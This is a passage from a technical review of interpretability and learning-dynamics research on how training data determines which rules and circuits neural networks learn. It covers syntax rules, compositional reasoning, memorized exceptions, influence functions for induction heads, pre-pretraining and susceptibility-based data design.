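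Experiments agreed with the theory. When the researchers trained the one-layer network on ranges of filler lengths between 3 and 15, accuracy on irregular sequences tended to rise as they raised the upper limit, and the network needed a wider range when there were more triggers. In many of its errors, it copied from the halfway position or from where the answer had been in the shortest training sequences, as a network relying on positional associations would. A three-layer transformer trained in the usual way, with all parameters learned together over many steps, showed the same shift less sharply, so the result doesn't depend on the single large update. But these networks have a separate vector for every absolute position, and Kawata and colleagues leave open which positional shortcuts form in models that encode relative distances, as many current language models do.

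### Which sentences teach a grammatical rule

Kawata and colleagues changed the ambiguous examples. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the ambiguous examples and changed the other sentences in the training set.

The main task was to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network can learn a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, or a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules move the same word in every training question, but they differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On a test made of such sentences, a network scores 100% if it follows the hierarchical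 rule and 0% if it follows the linear one.

The training set also contained statements that the network only had to repeat. Some were right-branching, with additional clauses at the end, as in the sentence about the dogs. Others were center-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." Qin and colleagues trained 50 networks from different random starting points on each kind of data. All of them answered the ambiguous questions perfectly. None of the 50 networks trained without center-embedded statements learned the hierarchical rule. Networks strongly favored that rule when all the repeated statements were center-embedded.

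Qin and colleagues explain their effect by what a network needs to predict the next word. In a right-branching sentence, the subject is next to its verb, so a network can predict the verb fairly well by counting which words follow each other. In a center-embedded sentence, the network has to keep track of the subject across a clause that varies in length and has its own verb, and a tree-like representation does this more efficiently. Once the network has such a representation, it can also use it to form questions, even though the sentences that decided the outcome were not questions.

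A second task gave similar results. Networks had to change past-tense verbs to the present, as in "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", where the hierarchical rule gives "smiles" and a rule based on the nearest noun gives "smile." When 5% of the training sentences were center-embedded, most networks scored below chance on right-branching test sentences. As the share rose to 50%, most networks learned the hierarchical rule for both kinds.

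### Mixed data and random seeds

When the training set contained both kinds of statement, the outcome depended on the random seed, which sets a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 steps and measured its instability as the average change in accuracy from one test to the next. Networks whose accuracy settled ended at either 0% or 100%, whatever the mixture. If one kind of statement dominated, most networks settled on the corresponding rule. With 10% right-branching statements, some settled on each rule, while many kept moving between the two during the 300,000 training steps. Training loss and accuracy on ambiguous questions were stable throughout, so neither would have revealed this instability.

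Qin and colleagues also varied the number of distinct syntax trees among 50,000 center-embedded statements. With fewer than five, networks were stable but applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen in training. With about 5 to 20, they were unstable. With 50 or more, they reliably learned the general rule. When 99% of the statements were right-branching and only the other 1% varied in structure, the same three stages appeared, but the networks learned the linear rule. More variety therefore moved networks from memorizing toward learning a rule, and the dominant kind of sentence determined which rule they learned.

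The scores of exactly 0% are strong evidence for the linear rule, because a network following no consistent rule would sometimes move the right verb. But Qin and colleagues inferred the rules from outputs and did not trace circuits. Their artificial language also has only 72 words.

### Two-step questions and the limits of substitution

A network can learn to answer questions such as "Who employs Ada's mentor?" in two ways. It can store the answer to each training question, or it can find the mentor and then look up the employer. Both strategies fit the training data, but stored answers don't help with new combinations of facts.

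Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, a paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026, calculated which new combinations a training set supports. In their task, the answer to a three-token input is

$$t = f_2\big(f_1(x_1, x_2),\, x_3\big)$$

where both functions are random tables. The network trains on inputs and answers but never sees the intermediate result, *b* = *f*₁(*x*₁, *x*₂). It can still discover that two pairs are interchangeable. Suppose "A B E" and "C D E" both lead to P. This suggests that "A B" and "C D" have the same intermediate result. If "A B F" leads to Q, the network can infer that "C D F" leads to Q as well.

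An unseen input is in the *k*-coverage of a training set if a chain of such substitutions connects it to a training example. Each substitution needs at least *k* shared contexts in which the two fragments give the same answer, and none in which their answers differ. In the example, E is the only shared context, so *k* = 1. Coverage is a property of the data, so researchers can compute it before training a network.

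Chang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 10,000 examples with a vocabulary of 50 tokens. The model solved inputs with more supporting contexts much earlier in training, while its accuracy on weakly supported inputs was still improving late in a run of 50,000 passes through the data. This difference is more informative about the network than its accuracy outside the coverage, which stayed at chance, about 1 in 50. Inputs outside the coverage depend on entries of a random table that the training data never used, so no method could have inferred them.

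The network's internal vectors also varied with the number of supporting contexts. Chang and colleagues compared the average cosine similarity of these vectors for pairs of inputs with the same intermediate result and for pairs with different ones. The difference was at most 0.28 for inputs with fewer than three supporting contexts, 0.43 for those with three and 0.50 for those with more. It was zero for inputs outside the coverage.

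They also proved how much data a learner needs if it relies only on substitution. For a vocabulary of *n* tokens, the required number of examples grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

$$N \sim n^{\,2.5 - 0.5/k}$$

The exponent is 2 for *k* = 1 and 2.25 for *k* = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as *k* grows. The exponent measured in experiments was 2.26, so doubling the vocabulary required almost five times as much data. It stayed about the same when the researchers enlarged the network from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. With 50 tokens, the network went from failure to complete success near 20,000 examples, about a third of the 61,000 possible combinations. Only 5,000 examples are needed to cover every test input with *k* = 1, so a single shared context is evidently not enough in practice.

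Substitution works badly when one token influences the answer in two ways. Chang and colleagues made *x*₂ an input to both functions. Two pairs with the same intermediate result are then interchangeable only if they also have the same *x*₂. Ordinary training didn't produce full generalization, even with 50,000 of the 61,000 combinations. After 36,000 passes through the data, accuracy reached 96%, but the network still had no single representation of *b*. Its vectors formed a separate cluster for each combination of *b* and *x*₂.

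Training the networks to write out *b* before the answer reduced the data they needed. For three-step questions, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76. The problem with *x*₂ shrank but did not disappear.

### Adding zero-step examples

Chang and colleagues included many two-step questions in their training data. A harder test is to train a network only on separate facts, such as "Ada's mentor is Ben" and "Ben's employer is Cleo", and then ask for the employer of Ada's mentor. Networks trained this way learn the facts but fail on the combined question. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, attribute this to a gap in the data, which doesn't require the network to represent Ben the same way when he is the answer in one fact and the input in the other.

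Their remedy is to add examples in which the network reads "Ben" and must output "Ben." These identity examples require zero steps and contain no new facts. With them, a 12-layer transformer answered nearly all combined questions correctly in the simplest setting, though its training data included none of these questions. When the researchers removed or corrupted some of the identity examples, accuracy closely followed the proportion left intact.

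To explain this, Lin and colleagues analyzed a one-layer model that, for each possible answer, adds up a score from each input token. The following scores, adapted from a construction in the proof without its small corrections, satisfy all the training examples.

| Input token | Score for Ben | Score for Cleo |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 |
| "mentor" | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| "employer" | −1 | 1 |

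The two relations also add these amounts to everyone else in Ben's group, the mentors, and Cleo's group, the employers. "Ada, mentor" gives Ben 1.5 and Cleo 0, "Ben" alone gives Ben 2 and Cleo 1, and "Ben, employer" gives Ben 1 and Cleo 2, so the model answers all three correctly. The combined question, "Ada, mentor, employer", gives Ben 0.5 and Cleo 1. The other employers get 0.5 because Ada adds nothing to their scores, so the model answers Cleo.

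This works because Ada has a score of 0.5 for Cleo, which no training example required. The score comes from a bias of gradient descent, which in this model approaches the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure that is lower for tables built from fewer shared patterns. Ada's row of name scores is half of Ben's, so the two rows share one pattern. The nuclear norm of these four scores is 2.5, but would be 2.83 if Ada's score for Cleo were zero. Without the identity example, Ben needs no score for himself, and giving Ada a score for Cleo would not lower the nuclear norm. The model then wrongly answers the combined question with Ben. Lin and colleagues proved for the simplest setting that their model answers every combined question correctly with identity examples and none without them. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a similar result in another simplified model, where the vectors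 for Ada and Ben align only if the training data include identity examples.

With the identity example, "Ada, mentor" and "Ben" both lead to Ben. Replacing "Ben" with "Ada, mentor" in "Ben, employer" gives the combined question. This substitution is an analogy rather than a consequence of the theory, because the formal definition of coverage applies only to inputs of equal length.

The model associates Ada directly with Cleo and answers correctly without the intermediate step of identifying Ben. Lin and colleagues call this a shortcut. It is no longer sufficient when Ada also has a teacher and a neighbor, each with a different employer, because Ada is then linked to several employers and the scores don't indicate which one belongs to which relation. As the number of such relations rose from one to nine, the accuracy of standard transformers fell steadily, in step with that of the one-layer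 model. Accuracy also fell in networks built like the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma language models. Correct answers to new combinations are therefore weak evidence for step-by-step reasoning when each person has only one relation of this kind.

Identity examples are probably less useful for models that have already trained on ordinary text, where repeating a name is a common task. Lin and colleagues found that checkpoints of the language model OLMo could reliably repeat the names that link two facts. *Identity Bridge*, an earlier version of their paper, reported no significant improvement from adding identity examples while fine-tuning pretrained models on real two-step questions.

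### Memorized exceptions on top of a general rule

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found that a network can use a general mechanism as part of recalling memorized answers, so the shortcut and the general rule are not always alternatives. They trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers and gave 5% of the 40,000 training sums a wrong answer, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. No rule of addition produces these answers, so the models had to memorize them. By the end of training, they reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and still solved nearly all new sums correctly.

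The network learned addition first. At 4,000 steps, it gave the correct sum, 5485, for almost all of the mislabeled problems, although it had never trained on that answer. The wrong answers replaced the correct ones only after about 5,000 steps.

On mislabeled problems, the network still computed at least part of the correct answer, then replaced it with the memorized one. Du and colleagues found this using the logit lens, a method that applies the network's final output step to the vectors of earlier layers to see which answer those layers favor. Layer 2 favored the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10% of the time. At layer 3, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

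To test whether the memorized answers depend on this computation, the researchers used two-step questions about people, again with 5% wrong answers. When they removed the information about the person linking the two steps from the network's vectors, the network became worse at recalling the wrong answers, even though recalling them doesn't require that information. The effect on correct reasoning was larger. Most of the connections that mattered for reasoning also mattered for memorizing.

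In the addition network, memorizing changed individual neurons only slightly. One neuron normally responded to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. For 3536 + 4028, whose sum of 7564 was mislabeled as 6108, the neuron's activation fell from 2.07 before memorization to 0.18 afterward, while its overall pattern stayed nearly the same. Restoring the activations of neurons in the higher layers to their values from before memorization removed most of the memorized answers and barely affected correct addition.

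A network can therefore score perfectly on mislabeled data and still have a working general mechanism, though that mechanism may not produce all of its answers. The shared circuit also makes it harder to remove memorized answers without damaging the ability to reason. Du and colleagues obtained similar results with 2% and 10% wrong labels, but they expect generalization to collapse if the proportion of wrong labels becomes large enough.

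### Different strategies from unchanged data

Training settings can also determine which of two rules a model learns, as they determined whether a model learned a geometry or a lookup table on the small ring of Noroozizadeh and colleagues. In *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) kept the data the same and changed two settings, the initialization scale (the typical size of the random starting parameters) and weight decay (the penalty on large parameters).

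The task used four operations, *a* (add 5), *b* (add 1), *c* (subtract 2) and *d* (subtract 8). The input "23 a b" gives 29. The four operations form 16 ordered pairs, and the training data contained all of them except "c d" and "d c". A network can learn the four operations separately, or it can learn each of the 14 pairs as a unit. Both strategies fit the training data, but a network that has learned only the pairs has not learned how to get 40 from "50 c d".

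The starting parameters came from a normal distribution with standard deviation

$$\sigma = d_{\text{in}}^{-\gamma}$$

where *d*_in is the number of inputs to a layer. For a layer with 400 inputs, γ = 0.2 gives a standard deviation of 0.30, γ = 0.5 gives 0.05 and γ = 0.8 gives 0.008. With weak weight decay, these three values of γ led to different outcomes. At 0.2, networks mostly memorized and did poorly even on new examples of familiar pairs. At 0.5, they handled familiar pairs but not the two missing ones. At 0.8, they solved both. Stronger weight decay also favored the separate operations.

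Zhang and colleagues tested whether the successful networks worked in two steps by blocking the information about the second operation. Inputs with the same intermediate result, such as "23 a" and "27 b" (both 28), then produced similar outputs in networks that solved the missing pairs. They mostly did not in networks that had only learned pairs, including some that gave the same answer to "c d" and "d c." The answers of such a network are consistent with the rule that order doesn't matter, but both can still be wrong.

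Zhang and colleagues explain the effect by complexity. Small starting parameters and strong weight decay lead to weight matrices with fewer independent directions, and four operations are simpler to represent than 14 pairs. Lin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they combined identity examples with smaller starting parameters or stronger weight decay, transformers regained much of their lost accuracy on questions with many relations, and the vectors for "Ada, mentor" moved closer to the vector for "Ben." Both settings also helped on SCAN and COGS, two language benchmarks that test new combinations of familiar parts, so their effect isn't limited to artificial arithmetic.

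## Finding the training examples that build a circuit

When a model has trained on ordinary text instead of designed data, researchers can estimate how much each training example contributed to a circuit after it has formed. Measuring the contributions directly would take far too much compute, because it would mean retraining the model once without each example.

### Influence functions

The estimate uses influence functions, a method from statistics that Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function approximates how a trained model would change if one example *z* counted slightly more in training. Let θ* be the parameters that minimize the average training loss, and give *z* a small extra weight ε. The parameters then change at the rate

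$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

The gradient ∇*L* is the direction in which the loss on *z* rises fastest, so its negative is the direction in which *z* pushes the parameters. The matrix *H*, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Its inverse reduces the push in directions where a small step would greatly raise the loss on the rest of the data. Multiplying by the gradient of any measured quantity *f* gives the influence of *z* on that quantity:

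$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

If the result is positive, more weight on *z* raises *f*.

In a simple example, a model with one parameter θ has to fit the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, with a loss of ½(θ − *z*)² for each. The best θ is their mean, 3, and the curvature of the loss is 1. For a new example, 8, the gradient is 3 − 8 = −5, so the influence on θ is 5. Adding one example to four corresponds to ε = 1/4, so the formula predicts that θ will shift by 1.25, to 4.25. Retraining on all five numbers gives 4. The estimate is slightly too high because the formula assumes θ changes linearly with ε, but it doesn't require retraining.

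For a network with 14 million parameters, *H* has about 200 trillion entries. Grosse and colleagues therefore used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and estimates its curvature from statistics of the layer's inputs and gradients.

A more serious problem is the derivation's assumption that one set of parameters is best and that training has reached it. Neither is true of large networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) reports that influence functions often fail to predict the effect of retraining a network without an example. They better predict how the network would change if it adjusted to the example while staying close to its current parameters and outputs. Grosse and colleagues therefore expected the method to miss the formation of complex circuits. Researchers need to test influence scores for a circuit by retraining.

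### A score for one attention head

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapted the formula to single parts of a model and then ran such tests. Usually, *f* is the loss on a test example and the gradients cover all the parameters. Chen and colleagues replaced the test loss with a score for one part, such as an attention head, and used only that part's parameters:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_{\text{part}}} L(z)^{\top}\, \hat{H}_{\theta_{\text{part}}}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_{\text{part}}} f_{\text{part}}$$

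where *Ĥ* is the EK-FAC approximation for those parameters.

For an induction head, the score is how much the head's output directly adds to the logit of the token to be copied, measured on repeated random tokens. The parameters are the head's four weight matrices, two of which determine where it attends and two what it copies. For a previous-token head, the score is its average attention to the preceding position, which depends only on the two matrices that determine where it attends.

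Restricting the calculation to one part of the model reduces the computation but leaves out indirect effects. An example that strengthens the previous-token head also helps the induction head that depends on it, but the method doesn't count this as influence on the induction head. Researchers must also know the relevant part in advance. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) tries to avoid this requirement by tracing examples to a simple model fitted to describe when a three-billion-parameter Llama model refuses requests.

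### Retraining with more or less of the influential text

Chen and colleagues used the four smallest Pythia models, which have 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. Pythia is a public family of language models whose training data and data order are known. The researchers scored every training sequence from the period when the head formed. For the smallest model's induction head, that was about a million sequences, from training steps 1,000 to 1,999.

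They then repeated the training with the same settings, data order and random seeds, but changed how the models used the most influential sequences, usually about 10% of those scored. In one condition, they inserted extra copies of these sequences shortly before or while the head formed. In the other, they blocked the gradients from these sequences, so the models learned nothing from them. As controls, they did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen sequences.

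Duplicating the influential sequences made both induction heads and previous-token heads form sooner, and deleting those sequences delayed or weakened both. The random changes had little effect. So despite the doubts about influence functions, the scores identified text that affects how a circuit forms.

The effect was also fairly specific to induction heads. The sequences chosen for one induction head in the smallest model had roughly ten times as much influence on induction heads as on most other heads, and duplicating or deleting them changed the other induction heads too. The heads were less stable in the 160-million-parameter model, where one induction head's score fell by 0.26 after one intervention while other heads became stronger. Following a single head in a larger model can therefore be misleading about the whole mechanism.

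In-context learning changed along with the heads. It improved when Chen and colleagues duplicated the influential sequences and worsened when they deleted them. They measured it as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the first 50, so a more negative value means that the model benefits more from the preceding text.

Chen and colleagues regard this result as causal evidence for Olsson and colleagues' proposal that induction heads carry out in-context learning. It is stronger evidence than the earlier observation that induction heads and in-context learning appear together. But Chen and colleagues changed the training data rather than the heads alone, and repetitive text could also train other parts of the model that use context. They acknowledge that such hidden causes remain possible. Copying also directly raises a model's score on their measure, so the score is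 weak evidence of whether the model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt.

### Tags, formulas and junk

The most influential sequences were highly repetitive, and many would look worthless to a reader. One was an XML file of color settings that repeated the same tags and long stretches of encoded data for each color. Another was a topology question in LaTeX that kept reusing the same symbols. Others were program code, database rows listing nearly identical university courses, and a string that repeated "Aczg".

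Such text contains many examples that train an induction head. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* quantifies this by the frequency and reliability of repetition. If four tokens in a sequence of ten repeat an earlier token, and two of those four are followed by the same token as before, the frequency is 4/10 = 0.4 and the reliability is 2/4 = 0.5. When "Aczg" repeats many times in a row, both values are close to 1. In ordinary prose, words such as "the" recur often but are usually followed by a different word than before, which lowers reliability.

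Short repeats explain only part of the effect. Chen and colleagues built a control set that matched the influential sequences in their repeated pairs and triples of tokens, and in other properties such as the type of source. Adding this set sped up the formation of the induction head less than adding the influential sequences did. The researchers did not determine why.

Many documents contribute to the head, rather than a few special ones. The top 10% of sequences accounted for at most half of the total positive influence. Influential sequences were also spread evenly over the period studied, although the head formed abruptly. When the researchers blocked the gradients from a random 95% of the sequences, the head's score still rose. They conclude that the head forms through steady accumulation, and that influential text speeds this up because it contains more of the relevant signal.

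The even spread of influential text across the training data doesn't show when that text works best. Chen and colleagues took influential sequences from early, middle and late steps and inserted them all between steps 1,400 and 1,500. Sequences from all three periods worked better than random text, but the test didn't vary when they were inserted.

The influence of a training example can depend heavily on the stage of training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a small network that learned the features of animals and plants. While the network was learning to distinguish animals from plants, the example "dog" helped it learn about sparrows. Later, when it was learning to distinguish mammals from birds, the same example made its predictions about sparrows worse. Briefly removing an example had the largest effect when its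 estimated influence peaked. In language models, the influence of tokens that continue a repeated pattern also changed suddenly at known transitions. An influence score from one point in training may therefore not apply at another.

### Generating more of the influential text

If repetitive structure drives the formation of induction heads, it should be possible to manufacture suitable text. Chen and colleagues did this in three steps:

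1. They took the 2,000 most influential sequences for the 14-million-parameter model.
2. They had a large language model, DeepSeek-V3, describe the structure of these sequences as templates, ignoring what the text was about. This produced around 900 different patterns.
3. The same model wrote a short program for each pattern, and the programs generated new sequences.

The researchers inserted this synthetic text into the training of all four models and measured the induction score at the end of the period studied.

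| Model size (parameters) | Synthetic sequences added | Score without | Score with | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| 31 million | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70 million | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160 million | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

Templates from the smallest model worked for all the others. For the largest model, they worked better than its own templates, which raised the score by only 2.6%. Researchers could therefore use a small model to find useful patterns for a larger one, though this rests on a single comparison. The added text had no visible effect on general language modeling or factual knowledge in the three models tested.

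Synthetic text is less varied than natural text, which limits its usefulness as more of it is added. In the smallest model, synthetic sequences worked better than the same number of influential natural ones for amounts up to 50,000, probably because every synthetic sequence is a clean example of its pattern. With 100,000 sequences, natural text worked better.

The gains from synthetic text are modest, at about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and probably temporary. In the experiments with natural text, Chen and colleagues report that duplicating or deleting sequences mainly changed how quickly induction heads formed, and the models ended up with similar induction scores. The researchers measured the gains from synthetic text soon after the heads had formed, so these gains may also reflect faster formation. That fits the idea of steady accumulation, because almost any large body of text contains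 enough repetition to produce an induction head eventually.

For larger models, the evidence is only qualitative. Chen and colleagues calculated influence scores for induction heads in OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion parameters, which took 384 GPU-hours for the larger model. The highest-scoring sequences included tables of monthly figures, lists of episode titles and fragments of web-page code. Their repetition seemed more abstract than that in the top sequences for the smallest Pythia model. But they did not retrain the OLMo-2 models with more or less of this text, so its effect on the heads is unknown.

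### More induction heads without better in-context learning

A higher induction score doesn't necessarily make a model more capable. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* describes models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters whose training text included short artificial snippets, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At first, a snippet preceded about half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end of training. Each model used the same amount of training compute as a comparison model trained only on natural text, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

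With the snippets, the two smaller models formed slightly more induction heads, and formed them in earlier layers. But the snippets did not consistently make models better at learning from examples in the prompt. At one billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on simple tasks of this kind. The snippets also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 21.8 to 25.8 in the smallest model and from 14.1 to 14.9 in the largest.

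When the researchers removed the strongest induction heads from the one-billion-parameter models, performance on these tasks fell by 19.5% in the model trained only on natural text, 14.5% in the model trained with repeated snippets, 12.9% in the model whose snippets ran backward, and 8.7% in the model whose snippets ran forward and backward equally often. Models trained with the artificial text seem to have relied less on these heads, possibly because early training on such text creates several heads that can replace one another.

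These results don't contradict those of Chen and colleagues, who inserted a limited amount of text around the time the heads formed and measured a different kind of in-context learning. But they do mean that researchers who change the data to target a circuit also need to test whether the model depends on that circuit and whether the change is more useful than the natural text it displaces.

### Training on other text first

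Instead of mixing in special text, researchers can train a model on simpler or artificial text before its main training, a method called pre-pretraining. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, a paper from November 2026, investigated what such a first stage leaves behind. They trained transformers with 127 million parameters on one of five kinds of text:

- English, German or Turkish web pages;
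- English in which a part-of-speech tag, such as "noun", replaces every word;
- Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of brackets in which every opening bracket must be closed, but pairs of different types may cross, as in "( [ ) ]".

They then gave each model, called a donor, new random embeddings and a new output layer and trained it on English. This reset removes everything tied to particular tokens, so any benefit from the first stage must come from the attention heads and MLPs. The table gives the perplexity of donors trained on 100 million words (or a comparable amount of brackets) in the first stage. The columns show the amount of English training in the second stage.

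| First stage | Induction heads after first stage | 10 million words | 30 million | 100 million | 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | no | 250.4 | 90.2 | 46.6 | 33.2 |
| English | yes | 137.5 | 70.9 | 45.3 | 32.9 |
| German | yes | 163.4 | 77.9 | 48.5 | – |
| Turkish | yes | 157.1 | 78.9 | 48.7 | – |
| Part-of-speech tags | yes | 219.4 | 81.1 | 47.2 | – |
| Shuffle-Dyck | no | 242.6 | 82.9 | 44.9 | 32.2 |

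After 10 million words, the English donor's perplexity was 45% lower than the baseline's. German and Turkish donors had much of the same advantage, so most of the advantage can't come from knowledge of English. After 300 million words, the English donor's advantage shrank to about 1%, which is within the variation between runs.

Induction heads explain much of this pattern. In a run of 100 million words, the English donor's advantage peaked at about 30% while only the donor had induction heads. It mostly disappeared between 15 and 30 million words, as the baseline formed its own. The advantage of the donor trained on part-of-speech tags followed the same pattern but peaked at about 17%. The Shuffle-Dyck donor formed induction heads no earlier than the baseline. Bracket sequences probably give little practice in copying, because what follows one bracket poorly predicts what will follow the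 next bracket of the same type.

To test whether the circuit causes the advantage, Fittschen and colleagues copied parts of the English donor into an untrained model, then trained it on 30 million words. Copying the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads gave the model 79% of the donor's advantage. When they replaced the circuit's six heads with randomly chosen heads from the same layers, the model had 37%. Giving the donor's first layer and the circuit's heads new random weights left only 6% of the advantage.

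The first layer matters because its MLP supplies the same vector at every position, which the previous-token heads need in order to attend by position, whatever the tokens are. Copying the six heads without that layer gave the model only 15% of the advantage.

The copied weights might still contain some knowledge of language, so the researchers also built the circuit by hand. They measured how the donor's heads behave on random tokens and wrote weights with the same function into an untrained model. After 30 million words, this model had a median perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for the baseline. At this stage, a working induction circuit apparently helped as much as 100 million words of earlier training on English.

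Training on a different kind of data first may help only because the usual starting weights are poor. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which a model first trained on sequences from neural cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to a random rule. It confirmed that this first stage helps, reducing perplexity by 5.4%. But drawing the initial embeddings from a much narrower range improved a model that skipped the first stage by 9.0%, and the difference between the two models vanished. Fittschen and colleagues, however, kept their hand-built weights at the same scale as the random ones, so their model's head start must come from the structure of the weights.

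When Stern and colleagues gave both models the same total amount of computation, using part of it on artificial text never reduced the loss on natural text, even when the alternative was to repeat the same 100 million tokens of natural text many times. When they added the artificial text on top of normal training, it helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of natural text, but with their best starting weights the benefit was gone by one billion. Fittschen and colleagues also gave their donors extra training, so their results show what carries over but not how best to use a fixed amount of computation.

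Stern and colleagues also found that models began losing their ability to predict the artificial text as soon as the main training started. Mixing the same text into every batch prevented this, but did not significantly improve the models' predictions of natural text. The researchers suspect that the models lose useful structure along with the ability. The induction circuit, however, survived the change of data. When Fittschen and colleagues trained the same English donor three times with different random seeds, its induction heads stayed in almost the same positions, whereas three runs from one untrained network had no induction head in common. Copying still helps a model predict English text, so the circuit remained useful in the second stage.

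The lasting effect of Shuffle-Dyck is less clear. After 300 million words, its donor had a perplexity 3% below the baseline's and outperformed the English donor in all three runs. This result comes from a single donor, and Fittschen and colleagues did not look for the mechanism. If it holds up, the first-stage text that helps most at the beginning is not the text that helps most later, because a model soon learns to copy from ordinary English anyway.

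## Computing a data change from a desired mechanism

Chen and colleagues started with a circuit that had already formed and searched for the training text that caused it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, propose a method for calculating how to change the training data so that a desired mechanism forms. They describe a trained network's internal structure with a few numbers and measure how these numbers change when they give an individual training example slightly more weight. Then they solve for the example weights that would move the numbers in the desired direction.

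### How tightly a solution constrains the parameters

To compare two solutions, Wang and Murfet use the local learning coefficient, λ, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced as a measure of complexity in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. Let *w*\* be the parameters of a trained network, and consider all nearby parameter settings whose loss is higher by less than some tolerance ε. The volume of this region shrinks with the tolerance, roughly as

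$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

Halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so specifying a setting that meets the stricter tolerance takes λ more bits.

If a model has one parameter and a loss of *w*², the settings within the tolerance lie between −√ε and √ε, a range of length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. With two parameters and a loss of *w*₁² + *w*₂², the region is a disk of area πε, and λ is 1. If the loss is only *w*₁², the second parameter can vary freely, and λ is 1/2 again. A low coefficient therefore means that many changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss.

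The coefficient matters because of a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. A Bayesian learner doesn't choose one setting. It gives every setting a probability, called the posterior, which is higher for settings that fit the *n* training examples better. For the regions around two solutions, A and B, the theory gives

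$$\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B} \approx n\,(L_B - L_A) + (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\ln n$$

where *L* is the average training loss. This is the trade-off between loss and complexity that Carroll and colleagues used to explain transience. If both solutions fit the data equally well, the first term is zero, and the solution with the lower coefficient has the higher probability. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 between the coefficients makes A about 100 times as probable as B.

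A solution's coefficient depends on the data as well as on the solution itself. Researchers who want A could therefore look for data on which both solutions are still correct but B has a higher coefficient.

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with millions of parameters, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. Starting from *w*\*, they run gradient descent with added noise and a pull back toward *w*\*, and record how much the loss rises on average:

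$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\,\big(\langle L\rangle - L(w^*)\big)$$

The angle brackets stand for the average over the sampled settings, and a smaller β means more noise. If we ignore the pull, the average for the loss *w*² is 1/(2*n*β), which gives the same coefficient of 1/2 as before.

### Susceptibility

In physics, susceptibility describes how strongly a system responds to an outside influence, such as how a material's magnetization changes in a magnetic field. Here the influence is a small change in the data. Let φ be any quantity that depends on the parameters, such as the rise in loss, *L*(*w*) − *L*(*w*\*), and let *h* be a small extra share of the training data given to example *x*. The susceptibility of φ to *x* is

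$$\chi_x = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d\langle\varphi\rangle}{dh} = -\,\text{Cov}\big[\varphi,\; \ell_x - L\big]$$

where ℓₓ is the loss on *x* and *L* is the average loss. The covariance on the right shows whether two quantities rise and fall together across the sampled settings, so researchers can calculate the response to every example from the same samples, without retraining.

The formula works because extra weight on *x* makes settings that have high loss on *x* less probable. If φ tends to be high in those settings, its average falls. Suppose the sampler finds two settings equally often. In the first, φ is 1 and the loss on *x* is 0.2 above average. In the second, φ is 3 and the loss is 0.2 below average. The covariance is −0.2, so the susceptibility is +0.2. More weight on *x* shifts probability toward the second setting and raises the average of φ.

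*Structural Inference* (2025) introduced this measurement for language models. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, proved that such estimates approach the true susceptibilities as the amount of data grows. Unlike the influence functions that Chen and colleagues used, the calculation doesn't invert the Hessian, because the spread of the samples already reflects the shape of the loss around the solution.

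### From a target to new weights

Suppose researchers track a few quantities and have many training examples. They arrange the susceptibilities in a matrix χ with one row per quantity and one column per example. If *dh* lists small changes in the weights of the examples, the quantities change by

$$d\mu = \chi\,dh$$

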